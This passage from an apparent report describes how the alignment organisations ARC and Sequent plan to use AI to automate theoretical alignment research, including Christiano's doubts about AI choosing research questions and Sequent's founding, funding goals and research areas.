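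### How ARC and Sequent plan to automate theory

ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work. When Christiano returned in 2026, *returning to arc* advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC automates itself as quickly as possible. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to ARC's conjecture about cumulative squared error, which shows how useful AI can be once ARC has a precise question.

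Christiano is less hopeful that AI can choose which questions to work on. He warns that AI's strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. In that case, people would become more of a bottleneck as proofs got faster, because they would still have to decide what to prove and what to do about the answer. The TASTE results are consistent with this worry, although the benchmark covers proposals for experiments rather than theory.

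Sequent, a non-profit founded in 2026, plans to work on a larger scale. Clark reports in *Import AI 461* that its founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from the alignment theory group Timaeus. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hope to raise $100–150 million at first. They would seek at least ten times as much if they could show they can explore many lines of research in parallel. They also plan to use automation, as the title of their announcement, *Scale and Automation for Higher Confidence in Alignment*, shows.

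Sequent's research areas include heuristic arguments (ARC's speciality), learning theory, game theory and methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. This breadth could make answers more useful to Sequent than to ARC. If somebody refuted the no-coincidence conjecture, Sequent could move people from heuristic arguments to another area it already understood, while ARC would first have to build an alternative. A proof could justify Sequent moving people into heuristic arguments from its other areas.
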